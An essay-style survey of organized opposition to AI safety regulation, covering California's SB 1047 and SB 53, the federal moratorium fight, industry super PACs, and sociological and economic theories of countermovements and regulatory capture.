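# How opposition to AI safety regulation organizes, learns and remobilizes

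## The bills, the opponents and the idea of a countermovement

Opposition to AI safety regulation is the organized effort of companies, investors, trade groups, think tanks and politicians to block, weaken or replace laws on the safety of the most capable AI models. It took shape from 2023 on, as governments began to write rules for such models. Its first large contest came in California in 2024, over the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047). The state legislature passed the bill that summer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The law would have mattered far beyond the state because, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Since then the argument has moved to Congress, New York and Brussels, and into the US midterm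 elections of November 2026.

### What a safety bill asks for

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions without separate training for each task. A frontier model becomes ordinary within a year or two, which makes drafting a statute difficult because courts must be able to determine what it covers. Most bills set a threshold based on money or training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

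According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and also passed a compute threshold adapted from President Biden's executive order on AI. For fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, the cost threshold was $10 million. Thresholds like these appeal politically largely because they spare small companies. They are also crude because they measure what goes into a model, so a developer who found a cheaper way to train could build something just as dangerous below the cost threshold. The drafters anticipated part of this problem and gave a state agency the job of updating the compute threshold.

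Above the threshold, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, publish it with sensitive parts blacked out, give it to the state attorney general and review it every year. Before using or releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", the bill's term for disasters such as the spread of biological or nuclear weapons, a mass-casualty event, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to be able to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor each year, and notify the state of safety incidents. The bill gave legal protection to employees who reported problems.

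The last component is liability, meaning who pays, and when, if a developer falls short. Under SB 1047 the attorney general could seek damages and court orders, as well as civil penalties in limited circumstances, such as actual harm to a person or property. An early draft required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, but the final text required "reasonable care", which is closer to the ordinary legal question of what a prudent developer would have done. Kohler noted that some advocates of regulation thought this and other amendments left a watered-down compromise.

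Later bills combine the same provisions in different ways. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, kept the published plans and incident reports but left out the annual audit. The Great American AI Act is a federal discussion draft from June 2026. According to *US Federal*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, its duties for frontier developers would include reporting, mandatory third-party audits and whistleblower protection, backed by possible civil penalties. Grande (2026) reported in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* that the draft would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models".

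Safety regulation in this sense is a small part of AI law. Utah requires some AI systems to disclose to consumers that they are not human, and Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination. Both laws concern how a system affects the people who encounter it. SB 1047 regulated how developers build the model, and much of the opposition objected to that.

### Who takes part

The companies that SB 1047 would have bound were its most obvious opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI all came out against it, and OpenAI argued in addition that risks to national security belonged with the federal government. Investors stand one step back from the rules but have a similar stake. Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm with holdings in many AI start-ups, fought the bill and later helped to fund Leading the Future, a super PAC. (A super PAC is a US political committee that may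 raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.)

Trade associations lobby for many firms at once, including some that don't want to be seen lobbying. Jennifer Barrera, president of the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), thanked Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, which she said "missed the mark", though she also called efforts to promote AI safety "critical". Free-market think tanks tend to object to early regulation on principle. One of them, the Reason Foundation, publishes the magazine Reason, which covered the defeat of a plan to suspend state AI laws in *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. The magazine warned in the subheading that nearly 100 state laws would stay in force, with nearly 1,000 more waiting.

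Open-source advocates worry instead about developers' freedom to publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and alter it. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who codirects Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, argued that SB 1047 would "shackle open-source development", because few people would build on a model that might be shut down. Li was reportedly developing an AI start-up at the time, which would have given her a commercial interest too. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, opposed the bill, arguing that it addressed hypothetical dangers and neglected demonstrable ones such as deepfakes and discrimination.

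Supporters of regulation organize too. State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047, and advocacy groups co-sponsored it, which in California means they helped develop and promote it from outside the legislature. One co-sponsor, Economic Security California Action, criticized the veto in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, called the bill "a bare minimum for effective regulation". One frontier developer, Anthropic, gave it measured support after the legislature adopted some of the company's amendments.

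These types do not divide neatly into two camps. Anthropic backed a bill that would have regulated it. Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi criticized a bill that a legislature controlled by their own party had passed. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 a year later. "Opponent" is therefore best read as a position on one bill. A list of a bill's opponents can be a poor guide to the size of any coalition, because someone who wants no rule and someone who wants a stricter one can both campaign against the same text. For example, six members of the House, three from each party, backed the June 2026 draft in the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). Ten days later, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described opposition from groups representing industry, civil society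 and labor.

### Terms from the study of movements

Sociologists have studied contests like this one for decades, mostly over civil rights, abortion, guns and the environment, and their terms apply fairly well here.

A countermovement is organized collective action that arises in response to another movement and tries to block or reverse its aims. *Movimentos e contramovimentos sociais* (Silva and Pereira, 2020), a review of the research, gives the example of religious conservatives in Latin America who turned to politics in reaction to the gains of feminist and sexual-diversity movements.

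Political opportunity covers the features of a political system at a given time, such as allies in office, that make collective action more or less promising. In the same Latin American conflict, for example, the legal changes that let feminist groups take their demands to court also opened the courts to their religious opponents. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, reviewed the research and found that scholars disagreed about what the term should include. A definition that covers everything has no explanatory value, because after any victory somebody can point to a friendly official and call that official the opportunity. Explanations based on political opportunity are more useful when researchers identify the opening before they know the outcome.

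Resources are the money, staff, expertise, members and access that a group can put into a fight. In *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements*, Laschever and Meyer (2021) studied the US gun conflict from 1945 to 2015 and found that financial advantages made gun rights groups far less dependent on attention-grabbing events than gun control groups were.

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that conveys what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done. In the abortion conflict, one side calls itself pro-life and the other pro-choice, and anyone who accepts either name accepts part of that side's argument. In the debate over AI bills, Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June 2026 draft, warned that a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" could leave the United States behind China. This frame presents the states as the problem and a single national standard as the remedy.

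A venue is the body that decides a question, such as a city council, legislature, agency or court. Supporters of same-sex marriage in Massachusetts won in 2003 before the state's highest court, where they did not need a majority of legislators. Preemption is when a higher level of government overrides or forbids the laws of a lower one. Most US states, for example, forbid their cities to pass gun laws stricter than the state's own. The clearest example in AI policy is the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Republicans put into a federal budget bill in 2025. It would have applied well beyond frontier safety. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Senator Maria Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles.

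### Movement, interest group or hired crowd

Calling the opponents of AI bills a countermovement is contentious because most of the money on their side comes from companies. When companies lobby against rules they would have to obey, they are engaging in an older and more common practice than building a movement.

Social movements, interest groups and paid-for grassroots campaigns are easy to confuse. A social movement joins many people and groups who share a cause in sustained public action, much of it outside the usual political channels, and relies on its members' unpaid work. An interest group has a staff, a budget and a defined membership, and presses its members' case through meetings with legislators, testimony and campaign donations. CalChamber is a clear example. In a paid-for grassroots campaign, a company or association hires consultants to find citizens who will write, call or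 show up on its behalf.

The business of organizing public campaigns for hire is large and established. Drawing on interviews, surveys and public records, Walker showed in *Grassroots for Hire* that Fortune 500 companies hire consultants to mobilize people against regulation, protest or controversy. Some advocacy groups buy the same service, so hired organizing doesn't prove that a cause is corporate. The recruits may also be sincere, as when a shop owner signs a consultant's letter and believes every word of it. The practice becomes a problem when the sponsor hides, which is known as astroturfing, after the artificial grass. In *The industry behind TurboTax's astroturfing*, Walker (2014) discussed Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, and argued that the most deceptive campaigns often backfire because journalists and advocacy groups expose them. But campaigns whose sponsors stay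 hidden don't show up in the evidence, so the true rate of failure may be lower than it looks.

A rough way to tell the three apart is to consider what would remain if the corporate money stopped. Many programmers who publish open models would probably keep objecting to rules they thought endangered their work. A trade association's campaign would end. A super PAC such as Leading the Future fits none of the descriptions well, because it needs donors and advertising but not members. The opposition to AI safety bills includes all of these, and how much of each it includes matters more than what it is called.

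Scholars disagreed over the term "countermovement" before the dispute over AI regulation began. Silva and Pereira divide the literature into two positions. One holds that a countermovement is by definition conservative, or the work of a dominant group, and resists change that subordinate groups demand. Large technology companies look like a dominant group, but it is hard to describe the supporters of SB 1047 as a subordinate one, even if they had much less to spend. They included Turing Award winners and a frontier developer. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored the bill, has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by a co-founder of Facebook.

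The second position drops ideology and class and applies two tests. The countermovement must come after the movement it opposes, and it must build its frames, organizations and tactics with direct reference to that movement. The campaign against SB 1047 easily passes the first test, because there was nothing to campaign against until Wiener introduced a bill. The first test is harder to apply to the 2025 moratorium. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was the top priority of major technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, and White House technology advisers backed it. The companies were seeking a change in the law that defenders of state regulation were trying to block. One can reasonably reply that the moratorium was itself a response to hundreds of state bills, but by then each side was reacting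 to the other, and asking who started it is of little use. David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg, whose 1996 article is the standard reference on the subject, suggested the term "opposing movements" for conflicts that have lasted this long.

Boies and Pichardo, two sociologists whose work Silva and Pereira discuss, also objected that the word "countermovement" makes elites sound merely reactive, when they often take the initiative. Pichardo distinguished elite countermovements from movements that elites lead on their own account. In this analysis, both kinds rely less on crowds than on what money buys: access to the media and to officials, skilled staff, research, advertising and political candidacies. Much of the opposition to AI safety regulation fits this description, so a lack of street protest is little evidence that the opponents are weak.

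Some research describes companies' repeated responses to opponents without calling the companies a countermovement. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 disputes in which affected people, unions or public-interest groups made explicit demands of those who build, deploy or govern AI systems. It found long exchanges in which institutions responded to a challenge and the response set off new challenges. The institutions denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted the means of complaint, or made tactical concessions. But the researchers chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so the sample can't be used to estimate how often any of these responses occurs. A demand aimed at a company also differs from a bill in a legislature, where companies are one of several groups petitioning lawmakers.

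Silva and Pereira rightly warn against calling every political act by a dominant group a "countermovement", and say that collective action by employers' associations deserves separate study. The term is defensible for AI if it means that people organized in response to safety bills and shaped their campaigns around them. It should not imply that the companies have or lack broad public support. Polls, membership figures and donor records can settle that question.

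### The main events, 2024 to 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 29, 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 in California. |
| July 1, 2025 | The US Senate votes 99–1 to remove the ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the budget bill. |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future, a super PAC with backing from the AI industry, launches. |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers. |
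| December 11, 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws. |
| December 2025 | Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signs the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law. |
| June 4, 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan release the draft Great American AI Act. |
| July 27, 2026 | The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones parts of the AI Act, enters into force. |
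| November 3, 2026 | US midterm elections. |

Some of these events are connected. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025), a notice from a privacy group, reports that the Senate struck the moratorium at about 4:30 in the morning. Within six months, the White House was pursuing a similar goal by executive order. *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the June 2026 draft responded to the administration's call for a federal standard. The European entry differs from the rest because the duties that the Omnibus postponed apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, and only indirectly to frontier models. It is on the list because the Omnibus changed a law that had already passed.

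Opponents of AI safety regulation seem to keep organizing whether they win or lose. They got the veto they wanted in 2024. In 2025 the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously and two large states enacted frontier laws, yet by 2026 the industry had a super PAC in the midterms and a bipartisan federal draft that would restrain the states. Perhaps each contest gave the opponents donors, allies and arguments they had lacked. Perhaps the companies had the money and the motive all along, and the bills only made this visible. Or the contests may be weakening the opponents more than the headlines suggest, by using up money and goodwill and driving partners away.

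## Two explanations of the opposition: bills create it, or the money at stake does

People who follow AI policy have two explanations for why the opposition persists. The backlash explanation is that an ambitious bill turns people who had ignored the subject into organized opponents, and they stay organized after the vote. The stakes explanation is that a handful of companies and investors have so much money at stake that they would have organized anyway, and the bill only determined when.

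If introducing a bill creates lasting opponents, supporters of regulation should hesitate to introduce one they can't pass. But if the opposition comes from the money at stake, waiting is probably the bigger mistake, because the companies have more to protect each year.

### How a movement produces its own opponents

The backlash explanation comes from research on social movements, mainly the 1996 article by Meyer and Staggenborg. They argued that a countermovement is likely when a movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten the interests of some population, and the threatened people can find political allies. *Kontrahnutí v perspektivách sociologie sociálních hnutí* (Vidomus, 2011), a Czech review of thirty years of this research, explains what each condition involves.

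Success can mean passing a law, getting an issue onto the public agenda or attracting press coverage. People don't organize against a movement that gets no attention. Any threat to people's interests provokes some opposition, but a narrow issue, such as protecting one stretch of forest, provokes less than one that touches something as broad as family, prosperity or freedom. Elites who feel threatened may become allies of a countermovement if they think it could reverse the trend, or they may settle for an ordinary pressure group.

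SB 1047 met all three conditions by the summer of 2024. It had passed the legislature, it threatened the largest developers directly and open-source programmers less directly, and its critics included prominent Democrats in Congress. The point about narrow issues may also help explain why opponents called the bill a threat to innovation, which seems to affect everyone, when few people have a stake in models that cost more than $100 million to train.

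Meyer and Staggenborg also argued that once both sides are active, each side's actions change the other's political opportunities as well as its own, so a win for one side can give the other a new grievance, a new target and a reason to try a different venue. Zald (1979), in *Macro Issues in the Theory of Social Movements*, had earlier compared the two sides to nations at war. Each has a pool of resources to use on several battlefields, and a movement that is strong on the streets may be weak in the courts. A victory on one battlefield moves the fighting to another. After the US Supreme Court sided with supporters of legal abortion, for example, opponents turned to fighting the use of federal funds, because they could not return to the Court without a new constitutional argument.

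This is why Meyer and Staggenborg expected such conflicts to start more easily and last longer in federal countries, such as the United States, Canada and Germany, than in unitary ones, such as France and Italy. In a federal system, the side that loses at one level of government can often appeal to another. Peleg, whose study Vidomus discusses, disagreed after examining the long contest between the settler movement Gush Emunim and the peace group Peace Now in Israel, a unitary state. Peleg concluded that a deep division in society matters far more than a division of powers. The United States gives opponents of AI bills plenty of venues, but it is less obvious that Americans are divided over frontier safety the way Israelis were over settlements.

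Mayer Zald and Bert Useem, in a 1987 chapter that preceded Meyer and Staggenborg's article, explained how a movement helps its opponents organize. Furuta and Bromley quote the key passage in *Globalizing opposition to pro-environmental institutions* (2025), which is that movements "create grievances and provide opportunities for organizational entrepreneurs" to define the other side's goals. The opportunity is as important as the grievance, because a bill gives people who dislike AI regulation in general something specific to do about it. They have a text to attack, a hearing to attend and a list of legislators to call. Zald had made a similar point in 1979, when he argued that groups often fail to mobilize because their activities seem to have little connection with getting what they want, and that an active adversary gives them something definite to stop.

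Zald and Useem also sorted conflicts by the state's role. In some, the authorities and the countermovement are practically the same people. In others, the two sides compete for the state's favor, either with little direct contact or while also trying to cut off each other's resources. A company that answers to shareholders can't easily sponsor disruptive protest, so countermovements with corporate money tend to use milder tactics, unless they are organized loosely enough for their sponsors to keep a public distance.

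None of these researchers thought that every success produces a backlash. Vidomus reports general agreement that crushing victories rarely do, because the losers see no hope of reversing them. Zald likewise warned against assuming that each side's mobilization always provokes more from the other, since it sometimes leaves the other side in despair. A success is dangerous when it alarms opponents but leaves them hope of reversing it. Jasper and Poulsen, two sociologists whose work Vidomus covers, described movements that win big early, while they are still fragmented, and then meet resistance so strong that they can't repeat the success. For example, the rapid gains of the Knights of Labor, a nineteenth-century US labor organization, provoked a powerful employers' countermovement, and the organization collapsed. SB 1047 was arguably in a similar position, because it got far enough to frighten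 the companies and then failed, which left the question of regulation open.

### The backlash argument applied to AI

Some people who sympathize with AI safety blame their own side for the conflict. They say safety advocates pushed early and hard for influence over governments, and made enemies of people in the industry who had no earlier quarrel with them.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, makes a more careful argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He published the essay two weeks before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares meant to alarm a general audience about advanced AI. Leicht thought that efforts to turn public unease into an organized mass movement would do more harm than good.

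Part of the harm would come from guilt by association. Public campaigns need uncomfortable alliances and simple slogans, and eventually someone goes too far. In Leicht's phrase, the movement then "creates ammunition", because opponents can blame everyone who works on AI safety for the mistake. That includes the experts who quietly negotiate the text of bills, especially if the same foundations fund both them and the campaigns. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can tell them apart, and Leicht doubted that it could in this case.

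Leicht's more original point is that astroturfed opposition sways politicians less. They care less about the 5,000 votes an anti-AI group might deliver than about the larger public mood those people seem to reveal, and people recruited by paid organizers reveal much less of it. Leicht thought the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws died because senators believed the anger about it was real. That anger reached them through figures on the populist right such as Steve Bannon, and the moratorium's backers had no good answer. If safety groups had spent the previous year building a movement on the right, the backers could have traced the phone calls against the moratorium to a few donors. According to Leicht, senior officials in the Trump administration were already watching the flow of safety money and dismissing advice connected to the major funders.

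Leicht also expected a mass movement to drift away from useful policy on frontier AI. Such policy changes quickly, and a movement organized around a fixed compute threshold would by now be defending an unworkable rule. Members who joined because of jobs, the environment or dislike of technology companies would pull it toward those causes. Leicht preferred narrow groups with a credible constituency, such as Encode, a youth organization that has worked against sexual-abuse imagery.

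The argument about reputation is plausible, but it supports only part of the backlash explanation. Leicht took for granted that AI safety has opponents and asked what would help them, such as better material for attack ads. The essay doesn't show that organizing by safety advocates brings those opponents a new donor or ally. Its target is also somewhat different, since SB 1047 was a bill that experts and advocacy groups helped develop, which is much closer to the work Leicht defended than to a street movement. The moratorium fight doesn't fit the argument well either. Leicht noted that PauseAI, a protest group, joined the campaign against the moratorium and escaped attention only because Bannon's effort was so much larger, so a safety movement took part and apparently did no damage.

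### Why a few large companies organize easily

The stakes explanation has its roots in economics. Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people in large groups usually don't band together to pursue a common interest, although many political thinkers before the 1960s had assumed they naturally would. If a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so a self-interested person lets others do the work, which economists call free riding. Olson allowed for exceptions when the group is quite small or when some special device makes individuals contribute. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom noted that the argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

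An invented example shows how much the size of the group matters. Suppose a safety law would cost the largest of five developers $100 million in its first year and the other four $25 million each, or $200 million in all. The law would be worth $2 to each of 300 million residents, or $600 million in all, three times its cost. Either side can move the chance of passage by 30 percentage points by spending $20 million, and smaller sums work in proportion. One dollar then moves the chance by 0.3 ÷ 20,000,000, or 0.000000015. Multiplying that by the amount a developer or resident has at stake gives the expected return on each dollar that developer or resident spends.

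| Party | Stake in the law | Expected return on $1 spent |
|---|---|---|
| Largest developer | $100 million | $1.50 |
| Each smaller developer | $25 million | about $0.38 |
| One resident | $2 | $0.00000003 |

The largest developer should pay for the whole campaign if it has to. The smaller ones would rather let it, a pattern that Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small" in *collective action* (2008), an encyclopedia article. If the five developers share the cost, each dollar returns $3 to the group, and only five companies have to agree. The residents would gain more as a group, $9 for every dollar, but raising the money would mean persuading millions of people to contribute when each would be better off not contributing. The law could therefore easily fail even though its benefits are three times its costs.

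Large groups do sometimes organize. Olson's explanation, which Econlib summarizes, was that an organization can sell its members something they want for themselves and spend the surplus on lobbying. Supporters of AI regulation have mostly relied instead on rich donors who care about the cause. Such donors are "conscience" supporters, people who back a cause without expecting to gain from it personally. Zald restated his and John McCarthy's hypothesis that the more money these supporters have, the more movement organizations will appear. Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for AI Safety fit that description well. The contest over AI bills therefore looks less lopsided than the example, because each side has a small group of large funders. The companies' advantage is that their giving can pay for itself.

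George Stigler (1971) extended the reasoning to regulation. The state can tax, subsidize, permit and forbid, so every industry has reason to see its power as a resource or a threat. According to ProMarket (2021), an online magazine about competition and regulation, Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers will out-organize scattered and poorly informed consumers. He concluded that an industry generally acquires its regulation and that the rules work "primarily for its benefit". This became known as the theory of regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase in his 1971 article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

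A second ProMarket essay, marking the article's fiftieth anniversary, objected that Stigler "overclaims". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a milder version of Stigler's argument from Sam Peltzman, another economist in the same tradition. Peltzman argues that a rule can improve health or safety and still favor large companies, because they can absorb its costs more easily. One example is the US requirement that drug makers prove new drugs safe and effective. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 are another. They imposed heavy administrative costs, and many small banks left the business.

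So Stigler's theory predicts that companies will fight rules that cost them money and seek rules that hurt their rivals more, not that they will oppose regulation in general. By that standard, SB 1047 was unattractive to Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its cost threshold exempted small developers, so the three companies would have carried the burden without gaining much advantage over start-ups. Anthropic's position is harder to explain, because it faced the same duties and ended up giving the bill measured support. Perhaps compliance would have cost Anthropic less because it already had its own safety policy, or perhaps its leaders' beliefs influenced its position. Either way, knowing how much money a company has at stake isn't enough to predict which side it will take.

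### The stakes argument applied to AI

Supporters of regulation who reject the blame for the conflict reason much as Olson and Stigler did. These supporters argue that the industry had commercial interests and an ideological dislike of oversight from the start, and that the safety advocates' bid for influence at most stirred up and organized existing opponents. They add that blaming the advocates treats an unregulated industry as the natural state and any attempt at oversight as aggression.

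That last point is about who is at fault, which doesn't settle what caused the opposition. Someone can think the companies are in the wrong and still think that a particular bill helped them. The claim that the opposition was already latent is more useful, but it needs independent evidence. Otherwise, any opposition that appears can be called latent, and the claim can never be proved wrong. Zald applied the same idea to abortion, where the evidence was good because institutions had upheld beliefs against abortion long before there was a movement to legalize it. The equivalent evidence for AI would be lobbying, statements or donations from before the first safety bills.

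Groups that campaign for stricter limits on political money also primarily emphasize the industry's financial stakes. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that the two leading AI start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, are each worth close to $1 trillion, and that the industry spends on politics when lawmakers are about to make decisions that affect it. By its count, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms. The Center says the oil, drug and cryptocurrency industries, among others, did the same when they faced regulation, and argues that AI donors are closely following the recent crypto model.

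The sum is large for political spending, but it is less than half a percent of the roughly $41 billion that the Center gives as the American AI market's revenue in 2025. The stakes explanation would predict this, since spending at this level makes sense for even a slight chance of a more favorable law. But the total includes money from Anthropic, so it can't be used to measure the opponents' strength.

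The history in the report also fits more than one explanation. The Center dates the heavy spending to late 2024. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, after months of argument. Donald Trump won the presidency in November and invited large corporate gifts to his inauguration. Meanwhile, the companies were growing quickly. The date alone doesn't show whether the spending was a backlash against the bill, a response to the growing amount of money at stake, or an attempt to use the political opportunity created by the new president.

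### A test on climate policy

Climate policy has a longer record, and Furuta and Bromley used it to compare the two explanations. They listed 548 think tanks, trade associations and other nonprofit groups that had worked against climate action. The groups were in 51 countries, and 350 of the groups were in the United States. They then examined 164 countries from 1990 to 2018 to see what predicted whether a country had ever had such a group.

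They measured economic interest by oil income as a share of the economy, greenhouse gas emissions per person and the size of the industrial sector. They measured commitment to the environment by the number of treaties in force, the age of the environment ministry, the number of environmental groups and the number of climate laws. Each commitment measure predicted the presence of opposing groups. In their model, a country with the strongest commitments had about a 50 percent chance of having at least one opposing group, compared with less than 20 percent for a country with the weakest. The economic measures were poor predictors, and countries with more oil income were less likely to have an opposing group. The results held when the researchers left out the United States.

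There are good reasons to discount this apparently clear support for the backlash explanation. The list leaves out for-profit companies and government agencies. An oil-producing state whose national oil company has direct access to the minister doesn't need a skeptical think tank, so it would appear in the data as a country without opposition. The dates are also rough. The researchers had to use each group's founding date instead of the date it took up climate, so almost half of the 51 countries count as having an opposing group from the first year. When the researchers counted groups instead of recording only whether a country had any, higher emissions did go with more groups in some of their models.

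The stakes explanation also predicts more opposition in countries with more climate laws, because a company loses nothing from climate policy until there is some, or a serious prospect of it. The study does weaken a cruder idea, that a country's dependence on oil is enough to produce organized opposition of this kind.

Accounts of how the climate countermovement began combine the two explanations in the same way. *Foundations of climate change denial* traces it to the Rio Earth Summit of 1992, when the environmental movement seemed close to winning international action. Furuta and Bromley put the turning point at 1989, when the Global Climate Coalition was founded, a year after governments set up the UN's climate science panel. In both accounts, the countermovement followed an advance by the environmental movement. But fossil fuel companies funded several of the think tanks that then helped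 to defeat the Kyoto Protocol in the United States. *Foundations of climate change denial* adds that far-right activists had lost their main cause when the Soviet Union collapsed and were looking for another, a factor that neither Olson nor Meyer and Staggenborg stressed. Opponents of AI regulation may have found similar help in free-market think tanks that already had staff, donors and a general case against regulation.

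### What each explanation predicts

Both explanations predict a burst of activity when a serious bill appears, so the burst doesn't favor either one. They differ over whether past fights matter. Suppose two industries face the same costs from the same bill, but only one fought hard against a similar bill two years ago. If only the money at stake matters, their campaigns should be equally strong. If bills create opponents, the industry that fought before should have the stronger campaign, because it still has the donors, staff and alliances from that fight.

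| | If bills create the opposition | If the money at stake does |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | New groups and first-time donors appear after a bill shows signs of success. | Companies lobby before any strong bill exists, and do more as the industry grows. |
| Size | It grows with the publicity a bill gets and the number of people who feel threatened. | It grows with the expected cost to companies, even when the rule is obscure. |
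| Membership | Many members have little money at stake, and they stay after the fight. | Companies, investors and their associations dominate, and the largest pay the most. |
| After a bill fails | Groups and alliances survive and move on to new targets and venues. | Activity falls to what the remaining threats justify, then rises with the next costly bill. |

Both explanations can be partly right. Laschever and Meyer found that both sides of the gun debate grew during policy fights, but the side with steadier revenue kept growing for longer. This suggests that events determine when a movement grows and money determines how long it keeps growing.

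Some of the predictions are harder to check than they look, especially the one about size. In a review of research on protest, Meyer described the historian and sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that groups with regular access to officials rarely protest, because they have easier ways to get what they want. The same is probably true of companies. A firm that can settle a matter in a private meeting doesn't need a super PAC, so a public campaign may mean that private lobbying has stopped working.

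Testing the prediction about failed bills requires a period with no new threat in sight, and AI policy has hardly had one since 2024. With hundreds of state bills pending, the companies would have had reason to keep spending even if the fight over SB 1047 had not changed them. The timing of particular donations, alliances and lobbying contracts is better evidence. If a donor first gave money during that fight, or two groups first worked together then and did so again on a later bill, the fight probably added to the opposition. It probably didn't if the same firms were already paying the same lobbyists in 2022.

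## What the opponents say they are defending

In their letters, essays and testimony, opponents of AI safety bills say they are defending start-ups, freely shared software and the American lead over China. They rarely say they are protecting an investment, and most say they want rules of some kind. The opposition may last partly because good arguments can attract people who have no money at stake. Much of the case comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), but academics, open-source groups and free-market think tanks also make parts of it.

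### Punish misuse and leave development alone

Perault (2025), who heads AI policy at a16z, argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have long regulated how people use technology rather than how engineers build it. No single law dictates the design of computers, but anyone who commits a crime with one is liable. Lawmakers punish murder whatever the weapon, without writing special rules for making hammers. They put no legal burdens on TCP/IP, a protocol for connecting computers in networks, but people who break the law online are still liable. Perault concluded that rules on model development don't directly protect consumers. Fraud law already applies to a fraudster who uses AI, whether or not the developer has to file paperwork. Prosecutors may need money and technical training, but they can mostly work with existing laws.

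In a letter to Wiener about SB 1047, a16z (2024) applied the same reasoning to catastrophes. It pointed out that federal law already makes it a crime to create weapons of mass destruction or launch large cyberattacks.

Opponents also worry that developers would be held responsible for crimes they couldn't foresee. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a campaign page from a technology trade group, quotes an example by the policy researcher Dean Ball. In it, a hacker who writes poor English asks a model for a professional email from the IT director of a wastewater plant, then uses the email to steal passwords. All the malicious code is the hacker's own. Ball compared investigating the developer to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang.

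Supporters reply that punishment after the fact is of little use against a mass-casualty attack. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, gave the example of al-Qaeda fine-tuning one of Meta's models for terrorism, and questioned whether the group would comply with California regulations. The state can't deter such attackers, but it can impose requirements on Meta before the company releases the model.

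In a 2025 a16z podcast, *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, the interviewer put a version of this objection to Perault. Perault said future models might conceivably need more than rules on use, and that existing law was a good place to start but probably not where policy would end. Perault still disliked preventive regulation, and compared it to acting against a person because a test had predicted a crime. The comparison is weak, since a safety evaluation tests a product, and governments require such testing for some products, including new drugs.

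Much depends on whether a frontier model is more like a hammer or more like a drug, which is partly an empirical question. a16z uses the term "marginal risk" for the danger that AI adds to what people could already do. Researchers can estimate it by giving novices a dangerous task, some with a model and some with only a search engine, and comparing how far they get. a16z's position looks sensible if the model barely helps, but if it helps a lot, the laws against bioweapons are not very reassuring.

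### The cost of compliance for start-ups

Peltzman's point that large companies can absorb the costs of a rule more easily than small ones also applies to AI start-ups. Suppose audits and legal advice cost $5 million a year, whatever the company's size. That is 5 percent of a $100 million budget but 0.05 percent of a $10 billion one, so a rule that is a nuisance to a large company could put its smaller rival out of business. In *The Precautionary Empire* (2025), Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, used the Dodd-Frank financial reforms as an example, noting that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since Congress passed them, while the biggest banks grew. Small banks had been disappearing for decades before that, however, so the law can't be the only cause. Jess Miers, a lawyer at Chamber of Progress, added that new developers would have to pay for compliance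 long before they knew whether they had a viable product.

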